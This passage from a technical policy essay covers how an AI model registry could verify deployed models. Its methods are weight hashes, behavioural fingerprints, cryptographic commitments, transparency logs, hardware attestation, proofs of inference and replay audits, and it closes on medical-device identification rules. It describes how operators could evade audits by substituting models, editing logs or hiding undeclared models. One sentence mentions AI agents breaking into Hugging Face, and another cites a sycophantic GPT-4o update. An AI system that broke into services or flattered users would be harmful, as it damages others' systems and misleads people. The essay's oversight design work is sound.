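| Leaked weights behind somebody's service | Outsiders cannot compute it | Can reveal the likely model; a planted one is stronger evidence |
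| Leaked weights with the units reordered | No match | Should still match, since the model computes the same function |
| Fine-tuned copy | No match and no hint of the parent | A natural one sometimes points to the parent; a planted one usually does |
| Minor update to the weights | Always changes, however small the effect | Can miss it, or confuse it with ordinary variation |
| New system prompt | Same hash | May shift, but often not enough to identify the change |

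The row on minor updates is the most important for a safety regulator. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o would have changed the hash. Whether it would have changed a fingerprint depends on the questions asked, since a model could become much more flattering and still name the same poets and colours. Parikh found a similar limit in one of his two unresolved cases, the developer's own service for Mistral Small 3.2. In two of three runs, the service's answers were closest to those of a newer Mistral release, and he could not tell whether the company was serving the newer model under the old name or the old model with some added text.

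A hash is probably enough for an open-weight model that people download and run themselves without modification. A registry needs both a hash and a fingerprint when outsiders have to check a service that runs the model, as they do with all closed models. Anyone can use the fingerprint to monitor the service cheaply and often, and an inspector who gets access to the weights can use the hash to confirm whether they are those of the registered model.

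The hash and the behavioural fingerprint have to describe the same checkpoint. If the developer files a hash and the registry takes the fingerprint from the public service, the registry cannot tell whether the service runs the hashed version. An independent evaluator could avoid this by loading the hashed weights, running the test prompts on them and filing the answers under the same entry. For a closed model, the evaluator would probably have to do this on the developer's own machines.

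One set of answers per model may not be enough, either. In the other case that Parikh could explain, a host's Kimi K2.5 gave the answers of its predecessor, Kimi K2, apparently because the host had switched off reasoning mode. The evaluator would need to record a separate fingerprint for each mode the model normally runs in.

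## Public commitments with confidential disclosure

Some of what a registry collects should stay confidential, such as the prompts for a fingerprint test and successful attacks on a model's safeguards. But a court can rely on a secret record only if it can rule out later changes. A two-part entry can meet both needs. Anyone can read the public part, which gives the registration number, the developer, the version's name, the hash of its weights and a 32-byte commitment. The confidential part is the full file, with the training compute, test results, system prompt and fingerprint prompts. The developer computes the commitment from this file, so if anyone changes the file later, it will no longer match.

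Either the regulator or the developer can hold the file. A regulator that holds it can compare developers from the first day, but thieves have a single place to attack. If the developer holds it, the regulator cannot leak it, but learns nothing from it until it asks, which defeats Hadfield's purpose of making models legible to the state. The developer might also claim to have lost it. Cryptography cannot force the developer to produce the file, so the law would have to treat a lost file as a missing filing. A sensible split would give the regulator the descriptive fields and leave the working attacks with the developer, which would publish a commitment to them.

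### Hiding, binding and the random number

The developer computes

c = H(data ‖ r),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and r is a long random number. It publishes c, and later opens the commitment by giving the data and r to an inspector.

A commitment is *hiding* if someone who sees only c learns practically nothing about the data. It is *binding* if the developer cannot find different data and a different r that produce the same c. Binding follows from the collision resistance of the hash function, while hiding depends on r. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a related construction, assuming the hash function behaves like a random one. An attacker learns something only by guessing the right r, and the chance of this is at most the number of guesses divided by the number of possible values of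 r. If r has 128 bits, an attacker who makes a trillion guesses a second for a century has a chance of about one in 10^17.

Without r, short facts are easy to guess. Suppose a developer publishes the plain hash of its training compute, given to two significant digits and known to lie between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Each of the two powers of ten in that range has 90 possible values, for a total of 180. A competitor can hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matches. Putting several facts into one hash helps little. If the record also held the parameter count and the number of training tokens, each with 270 plausible values, there would be 180 × 270 × 270 ≈ 13 million combinations, which a laptop could try in seconds.

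The registry also has to fix the length of the random number r. Otherwise a developer that committed to "49" (billion active parameters) with an r starting "0718" could later claim to have committed to "490" with an r starting "718". The joined text is the same in both cases, and so is the hash.

The hash of the weights should not include a random number, because anyone who holds the file must be able to recompute the hash. People without the file still learn nothing about the weights, because nobody can guess a trillion numbers. However, people who already have the file can recognise it from the hash. If a company sold an unmodified open-weight model under its own name, its entry would have the same hash as the original. Buyers might welcome this disclosure, even if the company did not.

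### Revealing one field at a time

A developer that makes a single commitment to the whole file can later reveal either all of it or none of it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call this the bundling problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. They give the example of a driver's licence, which shows a barman the customer's height and eye colour when he needs only proof of age.

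A Merkle tree solves it if each field becomes a leaf with its own random number:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ r ‖ field name ‖ value).

The developer publishes only the root. To reveal its training compute to a buyer, it hands over that field's name, value and random number, plus the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. For a file with the eleven subjects that McKernon and colleagues list, the buyer needs at most four of these hashes, or 128 bytes. Each field needs its own random number because the buyer also receives the hash of the neighbouring field. If both fields used the same number, the buyer could test guesses about the neighbouring field's value.

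*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) standardises a simpler version for identity credentials. Instead of building a tree, the issuer signs a list of hashes, each computed from one field and a random number called a salt. A person can then show her address to one company and her date of birth to another. The list takes up 352 bytes for eleven fields, so a tree would save little space. A tree would save much more for test transcripts, because proving that one answer belongs to a set of 1,000 takes ten hashes with a tree and 1,000 with a list.

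Several of the standard's rules would suit a registry:

- The hash covers the field's name as well as its value, so outsiders cannot tell which fields exist.
- The issuer can add decoy hashes. If only models that failed a biological weapons test had an extra field, the number of hashes would give the failure away.
- Issuers may not hide anything a reader needs to judge validity, such as the issuer or the expiry date. In a registry this would include a suspension.

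A weakness of the standard is that anyone who passes on a record can drop some of the revealed fields without invalidating the signature. A cloud company reselling a model could forward the developer's record without its poor test results, unless the developer also signed the selection of revealed fields.

With a salted hash, a developer can disclose a whole field or none of it. To prove that its model used more than 10^26 FLOP without revealing how much more, it could file "above 10^26: yes" as a separate field. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

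### Dates and public logs

A commitment stops the developer from changing its file unnoticed, but it does not prevent other kinds of misconduct, including some by the registry.

| Misconduct | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The developer edits its file after an incident | The published commitment |
| The developer files late and claims an earlier date | A root of the whole registry, published before the filing |
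| The registry replaces or deletes an old entry | A consistency proof between an old root and a new one |
| The registry shows an inspector one list and buyers another | Inspectors and buyers comparing the roots they received |
| The developer files a false figure | None of these |

Such a registry would follow the design of Certificate Transparency, which helps expose cases where a certificate authority issues a website's certificate to the wrong party. Laurie and colleagues describe public logs to which authorities submit each certificate. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, and it regularly signs the root of a Merkle tree over all its entries. In an AI registry, the leaves of the tree would be the public parts of the registry's entries.

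A root published on 1 March covers every entry made up to that point and none made later. Once other people have saved that root, even a developer and an official working together could not insert an entry dated February. The root proves that the commitments it covers existed by 1 March, but a developer may have trained its model well before then.

Replacing an old entry is just as hard to conceal. Suppose a buyer saved the root when the registry had four entries, and it now has seven. Under the tree rules for Certificate Transparency,

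root₇ = node(root₄, m),

where m is the root of the three new entries. The registry sends m, the buyer combines it with the root she saved, and she checks that the result is the current root. If anyone had altered one of the first four entries, no value of m that the registry could find would make the sum come out right. She needs a single hash here, and never many. For a registry with 5,822 entries, the size of China's algorithm register in November 2025, the proof would take at most 14 hashes.

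Logs are weakest against an operator that keeps two versions of its list. Each version can be internally consistent, so a user who sees only one will not notice the discrepancy. Laurie and colleagues do not include methods for comparing roots in their design, and they conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. A national registry could cheaply reduce this risk by printing its root in the official gazette every week, and other countries' registries could store copies of the root.

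A public log would also show whether a developer had committed to several different files for one model so that, after an accident, it could disclose whichever suited it best. The registry would need a rule that each version has one current commitment, with the earlier ones still visible.

Publishing the list could expose confidential information. Laurie and colleagues warn that certificate logs reveal website names that outsiders could not easily have discovered. A model log would reveal how often a company changes its models and, if it covered internal use, that an unreleased model exists. The registry could replace the names of unreleased models with salted hashes, but the entry dates would still be visible.

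The comparison with certificates fails on the last row of the table. Certificate logs rely on website owners to watch for certificates they never requested. A developer would similarly notice a registry entry that someone else had filed in its name, but nobody outside the company could notice a false compute figure, because the figure is secret. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and committed to 2.3 × 10^25, the commitment would still open correctly and every proof would verify. The commitment does stop the developer from later denying that it filed that number, which would help a prosecutor who had found the real one in the company's accounts.

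### Who should be able to read the file

Hadfield defends disclosure to the government alone by comparing the registry to the tax system. Tax officials see a company's commercial details because their work requires it, and nobody concludes that the public should see them too. She does not oppose public transparency, and thinks separate rules could require it alongside the registry.

McKernon and colleagues also want confidentiality, at least at first. Besides the risks of misuse and lost trade secrets, they worry that attackers could target people with access to a model, and that published details could encourage developers to race each other and neglect safety. They add that a confidential registry would be quicker to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies. That is a poor argument for permanent confidentiality, because people would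 need public scrutiny to find out if the registry's office had stopped reading its files.

Supporters of public records can argue that outsiders make good use of them. American patients can check that the government has approved a medicine and look for a cheaper equivalent. In AI, researchers could audit commercial Llama endpoints in 2024 because Meta had published the weights. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Anthropic itself published Mythos 5.1's score at turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, and publishing the score is probably harmless as long as the attacks themselves stay secret.

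Older registers divide their contents between the public and the authorities, as McKernon and colleagues summarise:

| Register | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines (Food and Drug Administration) | Basic information and approval status | Proprietary details such as clinical trial data |
| EU chemicals (REACH) | Classification and labelling | Full composition and manufacturing processes |
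| Nuclear material (International Atomic Energy Agency) | Very little | Quantities and locations, except from authorised staff and member states |

The medicine and chemical registers publish what a buyer needs to recognise a product and use it safely, and withhold how to make it. By that standard, an AI registry should publish each version's name, weights hash, status and date, and withhold training methods and attacks. McKernon and colleagues propose a public portal that would show only whether a developer had registered a given model. Adding the hash would bring the portal closer to the medicine registers at almost no risk.

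Commitments remove one objection to secrecy, because outsiders can be sure that nobody has rewritten the confidential file. But the 32 random-looking bytes don't show whether a model is dangerous. Bluemke and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, in which approved outsiders run specific computations on confidential material without receiving a copy. In 2023 Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand planned to open recommendation algorithms to outside researchers in this way. A researcher could similarly ask a registry how many models had failed a certain test, without reading any developer's file.

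### A regulator's signature on the commitment

To find out whether a filed statement is true, somebody has to examine the model. Agrawal and colleagues propose a scheme that attaches the result of such an examination to a commitment:

1. The company commits to its model and sends c to the regulator.
2. The regulator tests the model for the required property, such as fairness between groups, and checks that c is a commitment to that same model. The two use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, so the regulator never sees the weights.
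3. If the model passes, the regulator signs c.
4. A customer who wants a prediction receives c, checks the signature with the regulator's public key, and verifies during the computation that the company is using the committed model.

In the version that takes the least computation, the check in step 4 catches a substituted model almost half the time and gives the customer evidence that others can verify. A company that cheated on ten requests would go undetected about one time in a thousand.

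The commitment has to cover every weight. Agrawal and colleagues trained models to favour a disadvantaged group by a set margin, then looked for the single weight that would raise accuracy most if changed. In a model that predicts parole violations, changing that weight raised accuracy from 55.9% to 65.0% and cut the margin from 0.369 to 0.073. A company would have a commercial reason to make such a change, even though it would largely remove the certified property. These models were tiny. In a model with a trillion weights, changing one would rarely matter so much, but a small edit spread over many weights could.

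Step 4 requires far too much data transfer for a frontier model. For a model of about 8 megabytes, the check alone required the two computers to exchange about 2.2 gigabytes. If the data exchanged grows in proportion to model size, each check of a one-terabyte model would require about 260 terabytes.

A regulator could adopt the first three steps without the computationally intensive cryptography. The evaluator who records a model's fingerprint on the developer's machines could run the tests in the same session and sign the results together with the weights' hash. Customers of a hosted service would still need separate evidence that the servers run those weights.

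The regulator should sign the commitment c together with the name of the test, the score and the date, to limit the claim to what the evaluator did. If it signed only c, a buyer might think that officials had approved everything about the model. Signing the score would also suit a registry without a pass mark, since the regulator could sign bad scores as well as good ones.

When a regulator examines models, someone must also oversee the regulator, a problem that Bluemke and colleagues call recursive oversight. Officials could put their signed statements in the same public log as the developers' entries. Officials could not then quietly withdraw a favourable statement after an accident, and anyone could count how many models they had tested before release.

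## What an entry must contain for later checks

In 2023 Bluemke and colleagues suggested that a trusted registry of models and audits could let users confirm that a deployed model's answers come from the audited version. A signed commitment alone cannot confirm this, but an official can check the running service by hashing the weights on the server, collecting a signed report from the hardware, demanding a cryptographic proof, or re-running old requests on the registered weights. Each check requires information that the registry must collect in advance.

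### Hashing the weights on site

At a data centre, the inspector picks a server that is answering customers and copies the weights it has loaded. She should copy them from the GPUs' memory, since an operator could keep the registered file on disk and serve different weights. She then writes the weights in the registry's canonical form, hashes them and compares the root hash with the one in the entry.

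The entry must hold the hash function, the rules for building the tree, and a root for every format of the model the operator serves, including rounded copies. The inspector also needs to know where the servers are, and under McKernon and colleagues' design she would have to ask the operator.

Hashing a terabyte takes under an hour even at the slowest speed implied by Gan and Ghodsi's 2025 measurements, so staff time is probably the larger burden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

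The inspector has to trust the tool that reads the memory, since it runs on the operator's machine and a doctored tool could return the registered bytes. Her result also covers only the servers she examined that day. With an hour's warning, an operator could load the registered weights before she arrived.

### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation allows a similar check from a distance, as often as the inspector likes. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs:

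1. The operator starts the serving software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the operator cannot read or alter it.
2. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement. The signature traces back to the manufacturer's root key.
3. The GPU provides a separate attestation report.
4. The inspector verifies both and compares the measurement with the one on file.

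The measurement covers the software present at launch, but weights usually load later, so the serving software would have to hash the weights as they load and put the root hash in a signed report. The report should include a fresh random number from the inspector, so that the operator cannot send an old report. It should also include the key that secures customers' connections, so that customers can confirm they are connected to a machine holding the registered weights.

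For this check, the entry must contain the expected measurement of the serving software, the root hashes of the served weights, commitments to the system prompt and filters, and a list of acceptable chips and firmware. Somebody must also review the serving software's source code, because a matching measurement does not show that the program hashes the weights correctly.

Asad and Grunseid ran the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured services on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs lost about 1–3% of their throughput, while standard software lost 30–40% because of avoidable settings. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured losses of 4–8% on the older H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation layer added no inference overhead beyond that of the confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They did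 not measure how long attestation or start-up takes, and hashing a large model could add minutes to each start.

With attestation, the inspector has to trust the chipmakers instead of the operator's tools. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the chipmakers' root keys and firmware, and on the chips' resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing. He adds that it does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

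### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the inspector does not have to trust the chips either. The operator answers a request and then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the prompt. Anyone with the public commitment can verify the proof without holding the weights.

Proving an inference is still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an established system, takes 388 seconds to prove one inference of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to verify it. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) used Llama-2-70B, which is ten times larger. Registering the model took 5.4 hours, and one inference with room for only eight tokens took another 13.9 hours, mostly to run the model in a form suitable for proving. Verification took 46 seconds, but the proof covered only five of the 163 pieces of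 the computation.

Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) takes roughly 15 to 24 seconds to prove 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, or 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge and could reveal information about the weights, so a closed developer would probably refuse to use them. According to Song, the earlier system FlashProve hides the weights but takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove an answer as the servers take to process the prompt.

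Most of these systems also prove statements about a slightly different model, because they use whole numbers where real services use floating-point numbers. Lim and Yong compared the two versions of a small model, TinyLlama, and found that both chose the same next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a text. A registry that relied on such proofs would need an entry for the whole-number version and evidence of how closely it matches the model customers use.

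Song tries to avoid this by committing to the weights in the format the service uses, along with the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. But his default settings would let a provider skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. The design comes from a single independent researcher, and proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

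Lim and Yong conclude that hashes of the weights are necessary but not sufficient for a registry. The entry must also specify the tokenizer, the normalisation parameters, the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the proof software. Because the proof system uses its own kind of commitment, the developer must show that this commitment and the ordinary hash correspond to the same weights.

Verifiers still have to trust the system's mathematics and, in Lim and Yong's case, some initial parameters. Whoever generates those parameters may be able to forge proofs, so a real deployment would need proper supervision of that step. Lim and Yong have a commercial interest in the method, which their company plans to deploy.

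### Replaying logged requests

A replay is cheap if the auditor has access to the weights. The operator's log must contain each request exactly as the model received it, the answer, the version, the settings and the seed, which is the starting value of the random-number generator. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. She draws requests at random from the log.
2. She loads the registered weights and checks their hash.
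3. She gives the model each request together with its logged answer.
4. At each position in the answer, she computes which token the model would have chosen with the same seed.
5. She measures how far the logged tokens depart from these choices and compares the result with a tolerance.

A later check needs a tolerance because identical weights do not always produce identical text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they process together. In a sparse model, the other requests can also affect which blocks of weights a token passes through.

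*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of one prompt, although the software always chose the highest-scoring token. A rounding difference can change which token is chosen only when two are nearly tied, but the rest of the answer can then differ. The auditor therefore checks each logged token in its original context instead of generating a new answer.

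Many services choose a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so the auditor can reproduce it and calculate

d = (total for the auditor's choice) − (total for the logged token).

Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.30 for "blue", 5.29 for "grey" and 2.10 for "green". If the log contains "blue", d is zero. If it contains "grey", d is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "green", d is 3.20, which suggests a different model or different settings.

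To set the tolerance, the auditor runs the registered model on several acceptable machines and records the average d for many batches of tokens. She might set the limit so that only 1% of these batches exceed it. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

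A replay's ability to detect changes depends on which machines count as acceptable. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled different types of GPU for one sparse model, their basic measure could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. They excluded Hugging Face's software from that pool because its deviations in honest runs were about as large as those caused by the 8-bit memory. An operator would benefit from a generous tolerance, so the registry should record the tolerance and the machines used to set it before any dispute.

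The entry also needs the number format, the sampling settings and the exact version of the sampling code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives one reason the code version matters. Some software skips the random draw when only one candidate token remains. If the auditor's software draws anyway, the two random sequences no longer match, and later tokens can look wrong even if they were generated honestly.

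Processing existing text is often three to five times faster than generating it, and Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generation at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3 per million, replaying 300 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost about a dollar, not counting staff or a secure facility.

For closed models, *IMMACULATE* (2026) offers an alternative to replaying requests on the developer's own machines. The operator commits to the scores it computed while answering and later proves that they stayed close to those of the registered full-precision model. The auditor does not need the weights, but the operator has to do extra computation to produce the proof.

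### How many requests to replay

Suppose 1% of a service's traffic comes from an unregistered model and a replay always detects it. Each randomly chosen request has a 99% chance of coming from the registered model, so the chance that 300 requests include at least one substitution is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

For a service with heavy traffic, the number of replays needed to detect a substitution depends very little on the total number of requests. Rarer substitutions take more replays to find. If 0.1% of traffic is affected, replaying 3,200 requests gives a 96% chance of catching at least one affected request.

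Replays miss some substituted answers, however. If they catch only half, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%, and the auditor needs about 600 requests to get back to 95%. Short answers are especially hard to catch because a single one may contain too few tokens to reveal a 4-bit copy.

False alarms also add up. If 1% of honest answers fail the replay, an honest operator has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 answers. To keep that chance near 1%, the auditor needs a test that wrongly fails only about one honest answer in 30,000, or a second test for every answer that fails.

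If an operator falsified one piece of Lim and Yong's 70B computation, each partial cryptographic proof would have a 1.9% chance of detecting it. Detecting it with 95% probability would take 160 independent proofs. At 13.9 hours each, those would require about three months of computing.

If all 300 replays pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than about 1% of the logged traffic came from a substituted model. She cannot tell a court that a particular answer came from the registered model unless she replays that answer.

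### If the operator chooses or edits the logs

These calculations assume that the auditor draws from a complete and accurate log. If the operator chooses the 300 requests, it can limit them to ones that the registered model answered. If it leaves the unregistered model's requests out of the log, the auditor will not find them, however many requests it replays. The operator could also rerun those requests on the registered model and replace the logged answers with the new ones, which would pass the check.

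The operator should publish a commitment to the log at regular intervals, such as the root of a Merkle tree every hour, and the auditor should draw a sample only afterwards. Lim and Yong tested a proof system in which the commitment determines the sample. In their test on GPT-2, a cheat could try a new commitment every 12.5 milliseconds until the sample missed the falsified parts. Selecting the sample with a random number published after the commitment prevents this.

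Commitments cannot show that the log was complete to begin with. The service could give each customer a signed receipt containing a hash of the request and answer. The customer could then look for that hash in the published tree, but a missing or altered record would be visible only to customers who checked. Auditors could also compare the number of logged tokens with the company's bills. A stronger arrangement would have the attested serving software write and sign the log, so the operator could not edit it undetected.

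*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a data centre's traffic outside the operator's control. A device on the connections between the data centre and the outside world would hash everything that passes. The operator would keep the data, and an auditor could later demand any piece and compare it with its hash. Passive optical splitters would let each side observe the signals without trusting the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The scheme would work only if physical monitoring ensured that no other connection left the building.

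### A sample entry

The model, its developer and all the values in this entry are invented.

| Field | Example | Access | Check it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration number, developer and version | R-2026-0113, Aldermoor AI, Heron 2.1 | Public | All four |
| Date of receipt, signed by the registry | 1 December 2026 | Public | All four |
| Root of the original weights, with hashing rules | SHA-256, 7c1e…a904 | Public | On-site hash, replay |
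| Root of each served copy | 8-bit copy, 52b0…e17d | Public | On-site hash, attestation, replay |
| Commitment for proofs, with software version | 0d94…33fa | Public | Proof |
| Measurement of the serving software | 9f03…b6c2 | Public | Attestation |
| Accepted chips and firmware | NVIDIA B200, approved firmware list | Public | Attestation |
| Architecture and tokenizer | Full files | Confidential, with a public commitment | Proof, replay |
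| System prompt and filters | Full text and filter files | Confidential, with a public commitment | Attestation, replay |
| Sampling rule | Temperature 1.0, sampler version 4.2 | Public | Proof, replay |
| Replay tolerance | Average d up to 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, on three listed machines | Public | Replay |
| Log rules | Hourly root, signing key, records kept three years | Public | Replay |
| Data centres and outside hosts | Two addresses, one cloud company | Confidential | On-site hash |
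| Preserved copy of the weights | Kept until December 2033 | Date public, location confidential | Replay |
| Fingerprint prompts and answers | 200 prompts | Confidential | Routine monitoring that may lead to one of the four |

The table omits training compute, parameter count and training data size, which are prominent in McKernon and colleagues' list. They help a regulator decide which models deserve attention, but none of the four checks needs them as separate fields.

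Publishing the tolerance lets a dishonest host know how far it can depart from the registered model. Keeping it secret would be worse, because an accused company could not contest the result and outsiders could not object to a limit that was too loose.

The log rules apply to the operator, which may not be the developer. A cloud company that hosts Heron 2.1 would need to have its own signing key and preserve its own records. The requests should stay out of the registry because they contain customers' conversations.

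### What no field can establish

The entry cannot show that Aldermoor has no second, undeclared model. All four checks start from something the company has disclosed or an inspector has found, such as a server, a connection or a log. A model that runs on other servers and is used only by the company's staff might not show up in any of the checks. The OpenAI research model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so customers' receipts would not have revealed it.

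Finding such a model means looking for unexplained computing capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspections of suspected sites, satellite and infrared images, and information from companies that supply data centres. For known data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing the building's power draw with what its declared chips should use.

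These methods are better at finding a hidden data centre than a hidden model. According to Asad and Grunseid, a B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them have nearly 1.5 terabytes, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, those eight would be 0.008% of the total, far too few to stand out in a power reading. They would also pass the chip count if the operator had declared them. Cankaya and colleagues' device could make it harder to send the undeclared model's results out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the company from running the model inside.

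## Unique Device Identification for medical software as a template

The sample entry for Heron 2.1 has a registration number for that version but no rule for when an update becomes a new version. Medical device regulators have written such rules for software. Their Unique Device Identification (UDI) system gives each covered device a two-part code that identifies its version or model and its production unit. Each device also has a database entry that people can look up.

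### The two parts of the code

The US rules are in *Unique Device Identification* (2013), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. A device's code begins with a *device identifier*, a fixed number for the version or model and the company that labels it, usually the manufacturer. A *production identifier* follows, with the lot number, serial number, expiry date or manufacturing date if they are on the label. Two pacemakers of the same model share a device identifier but have different serial numbers.

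Private organisations accredited by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run the numbering systems. They must offer every company the same fair terms and guard against conflicts of interest. Accreditation lasts three years at first and seven years on renewal. The FDA can issue codes itself if no accredited body exists or if the fees would hurt many small businesses.

A device identifier permanently belongs to one version or model. A company may not reuse a discontinued device's identifier for another device. If a company relabels someone else's device, it must assign a new identifier and keep a record of the old one.

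The company files each version or model in the FDA's Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID). The record includes the trade name, any version number on the label, the identifier it replaces, and the number of the FDA submission that cleared or approved the device. If the FDA suspects a mistake, the company has 30 days to correct or explain the entry. After that, the FDA can change or delete it. The record shows which kinds of production identifier the label carries, but not the individual lot or serial numbers, so a hospital needs its own record of those numbers to find devices from a faulty lot.

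The EU sets out its version in Annex VI of the Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). The annex calls the two parts UDI-DI and UDI-PI and adds a level above them, the Basic UDI-DI. *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018) explains that the Basic UDI-DI connects software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design. This non-binding guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

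### Which software changes need a new device identifier

Copies of a program are identical, so a serial number for each would be little use. US rules treat a software version as a kind of lot, and FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2021) concludes that a version number on the label belongs in the production identifier. *Medical Device Apps*, an introduction for developers, describes the same practice in the EU, where each version, but not each download, gets its own production identifier (UDI-PI).

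US and EU rules differ on when the device identifier must change. In the US, a "version or model" covers all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition are the same "within limits set by the labeler", so the company largely decides how much a product can change before it needs a new identifier. The EU instead lists the software changes that require a new one.

| Change to the software | What the EU requires |
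|---|---|
| Its original performance | New UDI-DI |
| Its safety or intended use | New UDI-DI |
| How it interprets data | New UDI-DI |
| Its name, critical warnings or the language of its interface | New UDI-DI |
| Bug fixes and security patches | New UDI-PI only |
| Operating efficiency, and usability improvements that do not serve safety | New UDI-PI only |

The Regulation gives new or modified algorithms, database structures, operating platforms and architecture as examples of changes that require a new UDI-DI.

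Suppose a company sells a program called Wristline that marks possible fractures on wrist X-rays. Release 3.2.0 has the device identifier W-100 (real identifiers are longer). In tests it finds 91% of fractures and correctly clears 90% of healthy wrists.

The company releases a security patch that fixes a vulnerability in the part of the program that receives images from the hospital network. The fracture-finding algorithm and its results stay the same. Under both sets of rules, the program can keep W-100, and its production identifier changes to 3.2.1. Hospital staff can check the code on the program's "About" screen to see whether they have the patch.

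The company then trains Wristline on more X-rays and releases 4.0.0, which finds 94% of fractures but clears only 86% of healthy wrists. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with a fracture, it misses 12 fractures instead of 18 and raises 112 false alarms instead of 80. In the EU, this change in performance requires a new device identifier, W-101. The Basic UDI-DI stays the same because the program still has the same purpose, risk class and essential design. A hospital that tested W-100 can tell from the new code that its test results may no longer apply.

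In the US, the outcome would depend on the company's performance limits. If it had defined W-100 as any release that finds at least 90% of fractures and clears at least 85% of healthy wrists, it could apparently keep the number. Only the production identifier would then show the change.

The EU Regulation also leaves unclear whether the company would have "modified" the algorithm if retraining had changed its weights but not its code or test scores.

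### How well the system has worked

Ceross and Bergmann (2021), in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, counted 2,628,409 devices added to the US database between February 2014 and August 2020. Europe has been much slower. According to the European Commission, manufacturers could enter devices in its database, EUDAMED, from October 2021, but have had to do so only since 28 May 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the Regulation. EUDAMED's record is too short to judge. The rules may also change, since the Commission has proposed simplifying them (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025).

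Software was hard to find in the US database. Ceross and Bergmann found 6,193 devices with "software" in their standard category name, but the name did not show whether the device was a program or a machine that contained one. They then identified 515 stand-alone programs using the FDA's product codes, which are three-letter codes for types of device. The true number is probably higher, because they left out programs filed under other codes. An AI registry would have the same problem if its entries did not distinguish, for example, a model from a product built on one.

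Names and model numbers identify a device less reliably than its unique device identifier. *Preliminary feasibility assessment of CDM-based active surveillance*, a study of how to record devices in medical records, found that different prostheses sometimes shared a model number and that one prosthesis could have several. Brand names in a manufacturer's catalogue also differed from those in the public version of GUDID, the official database, so its entries may be wrong or out of date.

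The methods of two studies suggest that most incident reports lack a usable UDI, though neither study proves it. The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a separate database called MAUDE. Ceross and Bergmann counted 5.1 million reports for 2015 to 2019, of which 215 concerned stand-alone software. They matched the two databases by product code, which identifies the type of device but not the product or its version. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which used reports up to August 2024, searched for reports by manufacturer and device name. Researchers would presumably have searched by UDI if most reports contained a usable one.

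Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices. They did not check how many contained a UDI, but other basic facts were often missing. About a third of the reports had no date for the event, compared with 22% for medical devices generally. Without a date, a manufacturer could not work out which version had been running, even with a perfect log of its releases. They suggest that manufacturers should notify the FDA, every three months if necessary, of significant updates to a device's training data or the conditions in which it is used. These notices would be less necessary if a new device identifier reliably marked each retraining.

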